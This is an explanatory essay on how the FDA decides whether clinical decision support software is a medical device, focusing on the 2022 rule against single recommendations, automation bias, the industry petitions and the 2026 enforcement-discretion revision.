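# One Recommendation or Several Options: the FDA's Rule for Clinical Decision Support Software and Its Use as a Model for Military Decision Aids

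## When does software that advises a clinician count as a medical device?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. It ranges from a reminder that a patient is due for a mammogram to a program that names the antibiotic to prescribe. In the United States, some of this software is legally a medical device, regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Whether it counts as a device depends partly on the form of its advice. Software that gives one specific answer is a device, while software that lays out several options may not be. Armed forces now use programs that propose targets and plans to commanders. A rule about the form of advice looks easy to apply to these programs too, but whether it would work depends on what the medical rule does and why the FDA adopted it.

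### What device status brings

The legal definition of a medical device, in section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, covers any instrument, machine, implant or similar article that its maker intends for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The examples in the FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* range from tongue depressors and bedpans to programmable pacemakers. Software can also qualify, even without hardware of its own.

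The FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation* describes the duties that come with device status. Makers must register their business with the FDA every year and list their products. The requirements before sale depend on the device's risk. Most devices in Class I, the lowest-risk of three classes, need no premarket submission. Most Class II devices need a premarket notification, or 510(k), showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market, and the maker cannot sell the product until the FDA agrees in writing. Most Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical data. Makers must also run a quality system covering design, production, labeling and servicing. The rules for that system have followed the international standard ISO 13485 since 2 February 2026. After sale, makers must report to the FDA any death or serious injury that the device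 may have caused or contributed to, as well as certain malfunctions.

None of this applies to non-device CDS, the FDA's name for decision support software that falls outside the definition of a medical device. The FDA does not review it before sale, and device law does not require its maker to have a quality system or to report a death to which the software's bad advice contributed.

Clinicians may still use software that counts as a medical device, but the FDA scrutinizes it. Many programs that read scans or heart tracings are on the market because their makers went through one of these routes, and a novel product of low or moderate risk can go through a separate route called De Novo.

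### The exclusion and its four criteria

Congress set the current boundary in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which added section 520(o) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. That section, codified in the U.S. Code under *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*, excludes five kinds of software from the definition of a device: software for hospital administration, healthy living, patient records, and storing and displaying test results, and, in section 520(o)(1)(E), some clinical decision support software. The exclusion applies to each function separately. If a product has one function that is a device and another that is not, the FDA may not regulate the second as a device, but it may consider how the second affects the safety of the first.

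Decision support software must meet four criteria to be excluded from the definition of a medical device. The examples below come mostly from the FDA's current guidance on this exclusion, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

Under Criterion 1, the software must not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor. A program that searches a CT scan for nodules fails this criterion, but one that works from the radiologist's written report of the scan meets it. For blood sugar, the FDA accepts a single laboratory result but treats the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. It concedes that there is a continuum between the two.

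Criterion 2 requires the software to display, analyze or print medical information, either about the patient or general, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines. This includes a potassium level in the patient's record, but not genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation.

Criterion 3 requires the software to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. A drug interaction warning to a prescribing physician meets this criterion, but an insulin dose calculator for diabetic patients does not, because its users are not health care professionals. Since 2022, the FDA has interpreted the criterion as covering lists of options but not a directive, meaning a single specific output that gives the user the diagnosis or the action to take.

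Criterion 4 requires that the professional be able to review the basis of the software's recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them. A program that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease can meet this criterion if, among other disclosures, it identifies the practice guidelines behind the list and describes how the patient's record matches them. A sepsis alarm does not meet it, because the FDA holds that a clinician facing a time-critical decision is unlikely to have time for this review. The underlying technique does not determine whether software meets the criterion. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the FDA's transcript of a March 2026 online meeting for manufacturers, an official who was asked about large language models said that software built on one may meet Criterion 4 if it sufficiently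 enables this review.

A software function must meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as a device, according to the FDA's summary chart, *Your Clinical Decision Support Software*. The number of options it offers therefore decides its legal status only if it meets every other requirement. Among the FDA's examples of devices is a program that offers a ranked list of possible diagnoses but fails Criteria 1 and 2 because it draws the list from an image. Another ranks treatments for depression and fails only Criterion 4, because the clinician cannot access the full reports of the studies behind the ranking or see which studies best match the patient.

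Nor did Congress mention the number of options. The phrase "automation bias" is missing from section 520(o) too. The nearest the text comes to either is the concern in Criterion 4 that a professional might "rely primarily" on a recommendation. Congress also gave the FDA a way to bring excluded decision support back under regulation, by finding that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The agency must first publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. The U.S. Code lists what it has to weigh:

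- how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software failed to perform as intended
- how far the maker intends the software to support a professional's clinical judgment
- whether the professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice
- who the intended users are, and in what setting they work

These factors don't include the number of options either. The distinction between a directive and a list of options comes from the FDA's own interpretation of the words "supporting or providing recommendations".

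### Guidance and intended use

The FDA published that reading as guidance, which describes the agency's current thinking and does not bind the FDA or the public. The word "should" in the guidance marks a suggestion, and a maker may take another approach if it satisfies the statute. A maker that does so has no assurance that the FDA will accept its interpretation. Any maker can ask the agency for a formal determination.

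Guidance is also easier to change than a statute. The FDA issued drafts in 2017 and 2019, a final version in September 2022, and a revision in January 2026, according to slides from the March 2026 meeting (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). The four statutory criteria stayed the same. The Cures Act also left intact the FDA's enforcement discretion, its power not to enforce device requirements against a product that is still legally a device. In 2026 the agency used that power for some software that gives only one recommendation.

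Both the device definition and the four criteria depend on intended use. The FDA's *Step 1*, part of an online guide for software makers, defines this as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labeling. The agency can infer that intent from what those people say, from the product's design, or from how they distribute it. A product may therefore count as a device despite a disclaimer on its packaging if its design shows a different intent. But the test concerns what the maker intends, so software can be non-device CDS even if clinicians misuse it. If physicians in a busy clinic accept every suggestion from a program without opening the explanation behind it, they are relying on it primarily, perhaps entirely. The program can still be non-device CDS, because its maker designed it so that physicians could review the explanations and did not intend them to use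 it that way.

Actual use matters to some extent. The FDA has told manufacturers in training material that it will regulate a product "labeled, promoted or used" in a way that meets the device definition, and it warns in the 2026 guidance that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets Criterion 4. But neither the statute nor the guidance makes the exclusion depend on measuring how much clinicians rely on the software once they have it.

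Within weeks of the Act, FDA Law Blog's *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation* (2017) pointed out that decision support benefits other doctors by giving them the expertise of the best ones, but that they are likely to rely on it more heavily than the best doctors would. The FDA now addresses only indirectly whether this heavier reliance makes the software a device. Its examples of software that meets Criterion 4 assume an intended user with enough time and training to understand the guidelines or assess the studies behind the advice. This is again an assumption about the user the maker has in mind, and the agency defines health care professionals broadly enough to include physicians, nurses, pharmacists, dentists and social workers.

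### Automation bias and the levels of automation

The FDA worries about reliance because of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system. According to the FDA, this bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a user follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which a user fails to act because the system gave no prompt.

Two invented cases show the difference between errors of commission and omission. In the first, an error of commission, a program recommends an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The record lacks a stay last month at another hospital, so the program recommends a drug that is a poor choice for an infection caught there. The patient has told the physician about the stay, but the physician prescribes the drug anyway because the program recommended it. In the second, an error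 of omission, a program warns of drug interactions, but its reference data lack a recently discovered interaction between two drugs. The physician, who would once have looked the combination up, prescribes both drugs and assumes they are safe together because no warning appears. A rule about how many options to show would not have helped in the second case, because the program displayed no advice.

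The FDA adds that automation bias grows when a situation calls for urgent action, because the user has too little time to consider other information. In 2022 it also cited automation bias as a reason to treat a directive differently from a list of options, on the reasoning that users defer more to one suggestion than to several.

Automation researchers had terms for such differences before the FDA wrote its rule. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) described a ten-level scale, from no computer assistance to a computer that acts alone, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

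| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the human makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the human afterwards |
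| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

Only levels 2 to 4 matter for decision support. When a physician is choosing a drug for a patient with high cholesterol, a level 2 program displays every drug available for the condition. The program determines what belongs on the list, and the physician does all the sorting. A level 3 program displays three drugs, having excluded the others because of the patient's age and test results. The physician can compare those three, but if the best drug was excluded, the physician has to think of it unprompted. A level 4 program displays a single drug. The physician can accept or reject it, but has to think to look for an alternative and come up with one from their own knowledge.

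At levels 2, 3 and 4, nothing reaches the patient until the physician writes the prescription. Level 5 is the lowest level at which the computer carries out a decision. The FDA's distinction therefore separates two kinds of purely advisory software, option lists (levels 2 and 3) and directives (about level 4).

A prioritized list does not fit the scale exactly, because the scale has no separate level for ranking. The list has several entries, like the output at level 3, but it puts one first, which comes close to the single suggestion of level 4. The FDA counts a prioritized list among the outputs that can meet Criterion 3.

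## How did the 2022 guidance separate a directive from a list of options?

The FDA first distinguished directives from lists of options in its final guidance of 28 September 2022. Under its first two drafts, from December 2017 and September 2019, software could recommend a single drug or test without counting as a device, provided the clinician could check the reasons.

### The drafts of 2017 and 2019

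The first draft, the FDA's *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017), contained one short paragraph on Criterion 3. It repeated the statute's wording and concluded only that software advising patients does not qualify. Whether software advising clinicians qualified then depended almost entirely on Criterion 4. Under that criterion, the FDA wanted the intended user to be able to reach the same recommendation alone, from publicly available sources.

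Several of the draft's examples of non-device software gave only one suggestion. One program suggested liver function tests before a patient started a statin, another suggested platinum-based chemotherapy for patients with a BRCA mutation, and a third suggested a specific increase in a ventilator's oxygen setting. The same group of examples included software that ranked alternatives, and the FDA did not distinguish between the two kinds. The FDA did classify a program that recommended a specific radiation treatment as a device, but the problem it described was a proprietary algorithm whose basis the clinician could not review. The draft offered enforcement discretion only for software used by patients and their caregivers.

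In the second draft, the FDA borrowed risk categories from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators to which it belongs. The forum's 2014 framework grades software partly by whether it informs clinical management, drives it, or treats or diagnoses. Under the draft, only software that informs could meet Criterion 3. The forum's definition of informing includes telling the user of "options" for diagnosis or treatment, so the word was already in the draft, but the FDA did not require software to offer more than one. It still counted software that "recommends treatment plans" as providing recommendations, but it ruled out software that determined a patient's treatment or gave a definitive diagnosis.

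The 2019 draft also proposed wider enforcement discretion. The FDA would not have enforced its requirements for two groups of low-risk devices for conditions that were not serious. The first group was software for clinicians that did not show the basis for its recommendations, and the second was software for patients that did show it. A program that picked a class of over-the-counter allergy drug for a clinician's patient, without showing the basis for the choice, fell into the first group.

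The FDA received 67 sets of comments on this draft. Some commenters wanted more enforcement discretion, others wanted less, and some found it hard to tell "informing" from "driving". In the final version, the agency dropped the risk categories and the proposed enforcement discretion. At an October 2022 webinar, FDA officials said that the guidance now covered only the statutory criteria and that older enforcement policies in other guidance documents remained in place.

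### From automation bias to a rule about outputs

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software meets Criterion 3 if its purpose is to "enhance, inform and/or influence" a clinician's decision, and fails if its purpose is to replace or direct the clinician's judgment. To tell these apart, the agency considered the level of automation and the urgency of the decision.

The 2022 guidance focused on the number of outputs and did not define levels of automation. The FDA wrote that automation bias "may be more likely" when software gives a single selected output than when it gives a list of options or complete information. In the next sentence, it stated more firmly that a user who sees a single output "is more likely" to accept it as correct without weighing other information. The FDA cited one conference paper, from 2004, in support. It also considered urgency because, in its view, time pressure makes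 the bias worse.

From these two claims the FDA derived a four-part reading. Software meets Criterion 3 if it:

1. provides a health care professional with information and options specific to a condition, disease or patient
2. stops short of a directive, or any other specific output, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment
3. is not for time-critical decisions
4. is not meant to replace or direct the professional's judgment

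The fourth part states the aim, and most of the test is in the second and third. Software has to satisfy all four, so a maker cannot make software for time-critical decisions qualify by adding options. The FDA did not define "time-critical" as a number of hours. When someone at the webinar asked for a number, an FDA official said it depends on the condition and the setting. He said software for emergency departments could still qualify, though decisions there would more often be urgent.

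The FDA illustrated the second part with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. A program takes the diagnosis from the report of a Holter monitor, a portable heart recorder, and gives the clinician a prioritized list of treatments. This program meets Criterion 3, but one that gives a single specific treatment does not. Suppose the list for one patient ranks catheter ablation first, a drug to restore normal rhythm second and a drug to slow the heart third. If the maker deletes the second and third entries, the program becomes a device. Its analysis and first choice are the same, but the physician no longer sees the alternatives. The FDA was concerned that a physician shown only ablation may accept it as the best course "even when it is not", and may be less likely to look for more information.

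### What counts as a list

The FDA set no minimum length for a list. When an FDA official was asked at the webinar how many options a program must offer, she or he said it might be "a couple, a few", or a lengthy list, perhaps in order of priority. Another official thought that a program offering physical therapy, medication or a procedure for back pain was on the right track, so the options need not be of the same kind. The first official said that advice to do nothing, if given alone, sounded like a single specific output.

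Some of the guidance's examples fit the rule only loosely. One program identifies the class of allergy drug likely to help a patient most, then lists the medicines available in that class. The FDA counted this as a prioritized list, although the software selects the class, which is the main choice, and offers alternatives only within it.

Other examples of non-device software give one specific piece of advice instead of a list. A program may warn that a patient with asthma should not receive a certain kind of beta blocker, advise a clinician to cancel a duplicate test, or remind a clinician that a patient is due for breast cancer screening. These examples might fit the rule because a warning or a reminder doesn't choose among treatments, but the FDA did not give that explanation. An official came closest to explaining them at the webinar, when he contrasted a suggestion that a patient might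 be a good candidate for a flu shot with an alarm about a life-threatening condition. That contrast concerns how urgent and forceful the advice is, not how many options the clinician sees.

### Outputs that fail

The FDA's list of outputs that fail Criterion 3 includes a specific course of prevention, diagnosis or treatment; a specific follow-up directive; a treatment plan for a particular patient; and a time-critical alarm meant to trigger an intervention, typically for sepsis or stroke. The FDA also treated two outputs that look less like directives as specific: a statement that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease, and a risk score or probability for a particular disease. It classed risk scores with diagnoses, even though such a score contains no recommendation and a clinician given a 12% risk still has to decide what to do about it.

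These choices reversed several positions in the 2019 draft, as the table below shows. In every row, the clinician can review the basis of the advice.

| What the software does | 2019 draft | 2022 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks several treatments | Not a device | Not a device |
| Suggests one chemotherapy drug | Not a device | Device |
| Recommends a treatment plan for a patient | Not a device | Device |
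| Identifies patients at increased risk of a complication | Not a device | Device |

The clearest example of the rule is a program that names one chemotherapy drug. The FDA told readers to assume that each of its device examples met any criterion it did not mention, and for this program it mentioned only Criterion 3. The program therefore uses the right kind of data and explains its recommendations well enough to meet Criterion 4, and it is a device only because it names a specific drug. Under the 2019 draft, a good explanation would have been enough to exempt such a program from regulation.

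An FDA official said at the webinar that the final guidance had not turned any product into a device, because the Cures Act had been law since 2016. This is formally correct, since the earlier drafts were never in force, but it would not have helped a company that had built a product around the examples in the 2019 draft.

The guidance had less practical effect on risk scores than its text suggests. A questioner from Duke University's health system asked about scores based on clinical consensus, such as one that estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease. The official pointed to a separate guidance document, under which the FDA does not enforce device requirements against simple calculations that clinicians routinely use. The FDA may therefore not enforce those requirements against a simple score from a clinical guideline, even if the score is legally a device. This policy does not cover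 scores from new machine learning models.

### Did Congress exclude only non-specific recommendations?

Sidley's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, a law firm's note to clients that followed the webinar, argued that the FDA had rewritten the statute. Congress had excluded software for "supporting or providing recommendations", the firm said, and the FDA had added the condition that the recommendation must not be "specific". The firm also argued that Congress cannot have meant automation bias to disqualify software, because all decision support involves automation. This second argument is weaker. The FDA claimed only that one form of output causes more over-reliance than another, and Congress could have excluded decision support in general while leaving the riskier form under regulation.

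The objectors have a better argument in Criterion 4, where Congress addressed over-reliance by letting the professional review the basis of the advice. If a clinician can see why a program recommends a drug, that seems to meet the statute's stated concern about relying "primarily" on the recommendation. Congress also gave the FDA a separate procedure for regulating harmful decision support, so interpreting Criterion 3 to cover the same software looks like a way to bypass that procedure.

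The FDA's strongest argument rests on the word "recommendations". To recommend something is to leave the decision to someone else. The definition of a device already covers articles for diagnosing and treating disease, and Congress excluded software that supports or provides recommendations to a professional *about* diagnosis or treatment, not software that diagnoses or determines treatment itself. An output that declares that a patient has tuberculosis is a diagnosis, and it is at least natural to say that it isn't a recommendation about one. If every output shown to a clinician counted as a recommendation, the word would add little to the requirement that the user be a professional. The FDA had read the criterion in roughly this way in 2019, when it said that definitive diagnoses did not meet it.

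A critic of the guidance described the law in similar terms. In a letter published by the Senate HELP Committee (2024), Senator Bill Cassidy, then the committee's senior Republican, accused the FDA of ignoring Congress and asked what evidence on automation bias the agency had reviewed. Yet he summarized the exclusion as covering software that "supplements and does not direct" a provider's care. His wording suggests that the FDA did not invent the contrast between advising and directing, although a letter written more than seven years after the Act is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2016.

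This defense works better for diagnoses than for treatments. When a surgeon recommends one specific operation to a patient, that is still a recommendation, and a program that displays "consider catheter ablation" does much the same for a physician. The plural "recommendations" also gives the FDA little support, since a program that gives one suggestion per patient gives many over its lifetime. And a list can be phrased as an order, as in "give one of these three drugs now," which lets the physician choose the drug but not wait.

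On their most favorable reading, the words of the statute separate advice from instruction by how strongly the software directs the clinician, while the FDA separates them largely by how many options the software offers. To justify this, the FDA has to claim that clinicians treat a lone suggestion as if it were an instruction, and do so less when they see alternatives. The text of the statute can't establish that claim about human behavior. If it is false, the FDA can still defend excluding software that diagnoses or gives orders, but it has little basis for treating "consider ablation" as a directive.

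Sidley also warned that if a program finds one outcome far more probable than any other, adding unlikely options to satisfy the rule may do more harm than good. For example, Enzyme's *CDS Coalition Seeks to Reverse FDA Final Guidance for CDS* (2023) pointed out that cardiology guidelines for atrial fibrillation generally prefer newer anticoagulants to warfarin, but recommend warfarin for patients with a prosthetic heart valve. A program that follows the guidelines for such a patient would recommend only warfarin, which would make it a device. Adding a newer anticoagulant would make the program less likely to be regulated, but it would be worse for the patient because the guidelines advise against that drug.

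### The petition to withdraw the guidance

On 6 February 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition petitioned the FDA to rescind the guidance and propose a new one. The coalition, formed in 2012, includes software developers, patient groups, clinical societies, health care providers and insurers. It wanted the FDA to state that non-device software "can indeed recommend a single diagnosis or single treatment pathway", according to Fox, in *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance*. It also asked the FDA not to classify software as a device automatically when the decision is urgent, MedTech Dive reported.

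*Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports that the coalition had earlier urged the FDA to exempt any software that lets physicians see how it reached its recommendation. When the agency declined, the coalition went to Congress, and by its own account this led to the language of the Cures Act. It drew the line at transparency because state medical boards, not the FDA, oversee the practice of medicine. It argued that if a physician can see the software's reasons and still makes a mistake, the mistake is a matter for the state board. The coalition objected to the 2022 rule because it did not exempt transparent programs that name one drug, which were exactly what the coalition had wanted to exempt. The legislators who voted for the text, however, may not have shared the coalition's purpose.

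Its procedural complaint was that the 2019 draft had not mentioned automation bias and that the public therefore had no chance to comment on the idea. The phrase does not appear in the draft, and none of the changes the FDA said commenters had requested was a rule about single outputs. This did not necessarily make the guidance unlawful, because guidance does not bind the public as a regulation does. Enzyme warned that such petitions rarely succeed and take nearly three years on average.

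The coalition also argued that there was no safety problem to solve. According to Medmarc's *FDA Encountering Strong Opposition to CDS Final Guidance*, the coalition cited a 2020 FDA review that had identified four adverse events and the next review, in 2022, which added none. These reviews could miss injuries, because makers of non-device software have no duty under device law to report them, and a physician who follows bad advice may never learn that the software was at fault.

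The industry's reaction was mixed. MedTech Dive reported that Bayesian Health and the Mayo Clinic found the guidance's clarity helpful. Bayesian Health makes software for detecting sepsis, and the Mayo Clinic was developing algorithms to find heart conditions in electrocardiograms. The rule about options made little difference to either, since both kinds of software fail other parts of the test anyway. Electronic health record companies were more worried. Their association told the FDA that hospitals often write and configure their own alerts, which left it unclear who would have to comply, Fox reported.

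The FDA had 180 days to give the coalition an initial reply. In June 2023, having heard nothing from the agency, the coalition wrote to Commissioner Robert Califf (McCarty, 2023, *FDA, industry coalition still at odds over September 2022 CDS final guidance*). In July, Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, filed a second petition arguing that the guidance violated the First Amendment by restricting the information that software could give physicians. On 20 December 2024 the FDA published answers to frequently asked questions, repeating that non-device software must provide information or options rather than a single recommendation. It had still answered neither petition, according to Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance*. The 2022 guidance remained in place until 6 January 2026, when the FDA issued a revision that supersedes it (Cooley, 2026, *Automation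 Bias and Clinical Practice*).

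## What did the FDA change in 2026?

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software. Under the new version, software that gives a specific output or directive still fails Criterion 3, so it is still a device. But the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion. The 2022 guidance had offered no enforcement discretion of its own.

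Commissioner Marty Makary said in a video that the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), a post by two lawyers on FDA Law Blog. The FDA did not ask for public comment before issuing the revision. Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a law firm's advisory, noted that the FDA's own regulations normally require a comment period for a change of this size, so opponents might challenge the guidance in court. The firm also suggested that the FDA may have skipped the comment period because it did not think it was changing much. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition had already complained in 2023 that nobody could comment on automation bias before it appeared in the earlier guidance.

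### The new reading of Criterion 3

In 2026 the FDA cut its reading of Criterion 3 from four parts to three by removing the part about time-critical decisions. The software must provide information and options, must not provide a specific output or directive, and must not aim to replace or direct the professional's judgment. Option lists and prioritized lists, including the ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation, still meet the criterion.

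The FDA also deleted the sentence that classed risk scores, and statements that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease, as specific outputs. It listed several risk scores as examples of software for which it will not enforce device requirements, but it did not say that risk scores meet Criterion 3. The table compares how the two versions treat software that otherwise meets the four criteria.

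| What the software does | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Lists several options | Not a device | Not a device |
| Gives one option when only one is clinically appropriate | Device | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce |
| Gives one option when several are clinically appropriate | Device | Device |
| Predicts a patient's long-term risk of a disease | Device | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce in its examples |
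| Supports a time-critical decision | Device (fails Criteria 3 and 4) | Device (fails Criterion 4) |

Products in the first and second rows can both go on sale without FDA review, but those in the second row have a weaker legal position. Congress excluded non-device CDS by statute, whereas the FDA can withdraw its enforcement discretion from one product or a whole category if it later decides that controls are necessary, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) pointed out. Gonzalez and Newberger could not see why the FDA had not just broadened its reading of Criterion 3, but they noted that enforcement discretion lets the agency change its mind.

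The law firm Cooley told its clients that software that gives a single recommendation can now be non-device CDS, and Arnold & Porter wrote that the FDA's examples of such software could satisfy Criterion 3. The FDA's slides for its March 2026 webinar label every one of these examples "Meets all criteria except for Criterion 3", which contradicts both firms. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) correctly states that the FDA kept its interpretation of the statute and changed only what it enforces.

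### What happened to automation bias and urgency

The firms also disagreed about the passage on automation bias. Arnold & Porter said that the FDA had removed it, while Cooley said that the FDA had moved it to Criterion 4. A comparison of the two texts shows that Cooley is right about most of the passage. The definition of automation bias, the errors of commission and omission, and the claim that urgency makes the bias worse now appear under Criterion 4 in the same words. The FDA cut the two sentences that tied the bias to single outputs and the warning about clinicians who see only one treatment, which had justified the rule about options.

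The FDA still cites the 2004 conference paper, but for a different claim. In 2026 the FDA moved the footnote from the sentence about users accepting a single output, where it appeared in 2022, to the sentence about urgency.

These cuts leave the rule with less justification. The only reason the FDA now gives is that software with a specific output does not serve the purpose named in the statute, "supporting or providing recommendations". This reason fits diagnoses better than suggested treatments. The FDA has not explained the cuts, and they are not a retraction. It may now doubt the claim about single outputs, or it may have found the claim awkward in a document that lets many single-output products onto the market.

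The FDA still says that it considers the "level of software automation", now under Criterion 4. In 2022 it explained this phrase by contrasting software that gives one output with software that gives several, but it has since removed that contrast and left the phrase unexplained. The phrase cannot mean that a single recommendation automatically fails Criterion 4, because in the webinar slides the FDA treats seven programs that can give a single output as meeting that criterion.

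The 2022 guidance said that software for urgent decisions fails both Criterion 3 and Criterion 4. In 2026 the FDA removed urgency from Criterion 3 and kept it in Criterion 4. The 2026 guidance as first released still had one reference to time-critical decisions in its discussion of Criterion 3, as Gonzalez and Newberger noted two days later.

On 29 January the FDA reissued the guidance, describing the change as a minor correction on pages 13 and 14 that deleted a reference to time-critical decision-making. Those pages contain a sentence about the lists that meet Criterion 3 and a cross-reference to that criterion from Criterion 4, both of which mentioned time-critical decisions in 2022 and no longer do. The reissue did not change the policy on single recommendations. The wording is still a little untidy, since the FDA still says that an alarm for stroke or sepsis fails "Criterion 3 or 4"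 and mentions urgency as part of the reason.

The FDA will still regulate software for time-critical decisions, as Covington observed. The new enforcement discretion covers only a failure of Criterion 3, and a program that gives one recommendation for a time-critical decision also fails Criterion 4.

### Three of the FDA's paired examples

The guidance contains seven examples of software that the FDA will not regulate, each followed by one or two variants that it will. The webinar slides add the criterion that each variant fails.

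In the first pair, a program gives a single score for a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, based on weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone the heart releases under strain. The FDA will not enforce device requirements against it. If the same program predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours, still as a single score, it fails Criterion 4 because the clinician's decision becomes time-critical.

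The FDA did not say where the limit lies between these two cases. In another example, it permits a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, which leaves a wide gap between one day and 90 days. The list of regulated devices also includes a program that uses daily readings to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need to go to hospital. The FDA calls that use time-critical but gives no time frame for the prediction.

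In the second pair, a program recommends one specific antibiotic after considering the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. In 2022 this would clearly have counted as a directive. Now the FDA will leave it alone, unless the program also analyzes spectroscopy data (measurements of how a sample interacts with light) to diagnose a bacterial infection. The version with spectroscopy fails Criterion 1 because it analyzes a signal. It might well choose the better drug, since it has direct evidence about the infection, and there is no obvious reason physicians would defer to it more. The FDA regulates it because Congress kept signal analysis under device law, whatever form the advice takes.

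The third pair concerns back pain. One program uses patients' history, the duration of their symptoms and the clinical findings to assign those with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway, such as conservative management or referral to a spine surgeon. A professional then reviews the recommendation and acts on it. The FDA will not enforce its requirements against this program, but it will regulate one that recommends pathways for acute back pain after an injury or in another emergency, where the patient may need immediate treatment. The second program fails Criterion 4. At the 2022 webinar, an FDA official had approved of a program that offered several kinds of treatment for back pain. In 2026 a program that picks one of them for the physician can also reach the market without review, but only through enforcement discretion.

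In most of the seven examples, the regulated variant differs in its data or its urgency. One variant also establishes a definitive diagnosis, which, according to the slides, directs the professional's judgment. But that variant fails Criterion 1 as well, because it analyzes images or signals. The FDA gives no example of a program that falls outside the policy because it named one option when others were also appropriate.

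In the guidance's main list of 32 regulated devices, too, every program that fails Criterion 3 also has a problem with at least one other criterion. The list no longer includes the 2022 example of a program that failed only because it named one chemotherapy drug. One program that the FDA counts as non-device CDS tells a clinician that a patient is in the FDA-approved population for a particular chemotherapy drug. An oncologist may see little difference between that message and a suggestion to use the drug.

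The 2026 guidance contains the rule against single outputs but no example of a product that the FDA would regulate solely for breaking that rule.

### Who decides that only one option is clinically appropriate?

The new policy depends on the phrase "clinically appropriate", which the FDA did not define. The guidance also uses the phrase in two ways. The policy applies if "only one option is clinically appropriate", which implies that every alternative would be wrong for the patient. The sentence introducing the examples describes software that provides "only one recommendation that is clinically appropriate", which could mean merely that the software gives one recommendation and that it is suitable.

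On the strict reading, a program could recommend only warfarin for a patient with atrial fibrillation and a mechanical heart valve, because cardiology guidelines advise against the newer anticoagulants for that patient. On the loose reading, a program could also recommend one of several equally good blood pressure drugs without mentioning the others. Almost any accurate program would then qualify, and little would be left of the 2022 rule.

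The strict reading is better supported because it follows the policy's wording, but the loose reading fits the examples better. Many infections respond to more than one antibiotic, and both further conservative treatment and a surgeon's opinion are reasonable for some patients with chronic back pain. Another permitted program writes a treatment plan for cognitive impairment that takes the patient's preferences into account, and more than one such plan would probably be appropriate for some patients. Risk scores fit neither reading well, because a score of 12% is not an option, and a clinician could respond to it in several appropriate ways.

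The condition would exclude almost nothing if the software's own output could satisfy it, because a program that displays only its top choice has always found one best option by its own calculation. The FDA nevertheless comes close to allowing this in one example, a program that suggests diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The program shows several diagnoses for some patients and only one for others, "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable". The output is set before the clinician sees anything, so the judgment that the alternatives are improbable must come from the program or from a threshold that its developer chose. The FDA does not say how improbable they must be.

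An improbable diagnosis can also be appropriate to consider. Suppose a program attributes a patient's chest pain to acid reflux and puts the chance of a tear in the aorta at 0.5%. A physician may still want to rule out the tear, because it can kill within hours. A program that drops every diagnosis below 1% would leave out the tear.

The program's estimate also depends on its data. In the invented case of the antibiotic and the missing hospital stay, the program might find exactly one appropriate drug because the patient's record is incomplete. Unless the program disclosed the gap, the physician would see the same display as if the record were complete.

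A source outside the program would be a firmer basis. If a current guideline recommends one treatment for a group of patients and rules out the others, the developer can document this before sale, and the FDA or a hospital can check it. DLA Piper predicted that developers might have to keep such evidence, including clinically validated data that support giving only one recommendation, but the guidance does not require this for the single recommendation itself. Covington noted that the FDA gave developers no method for making the judgment.

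In practice the developer decides. The FDA might disagree later, but it would first have to learn of a problem. It has said it does not intend to enforce the requirements of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act for these products, and those requirements would include the duty to report injuries.

### The case for the change and the case against

The main argument for the change is that the 2022 rule led developers to add unnecessary options. Covington's *What FDA guidance means for the future of health software* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the rule made developers "engineer artificial choice" even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best path. In *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), the physician Lazarus wrote that developers had deliberately diluted their products' advice with extra options, although medicine often has a best answer when the evidence and the guidelines agree. He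 argued that a program that gives that answer and shows the evidence for it could save overworked clinicians time.

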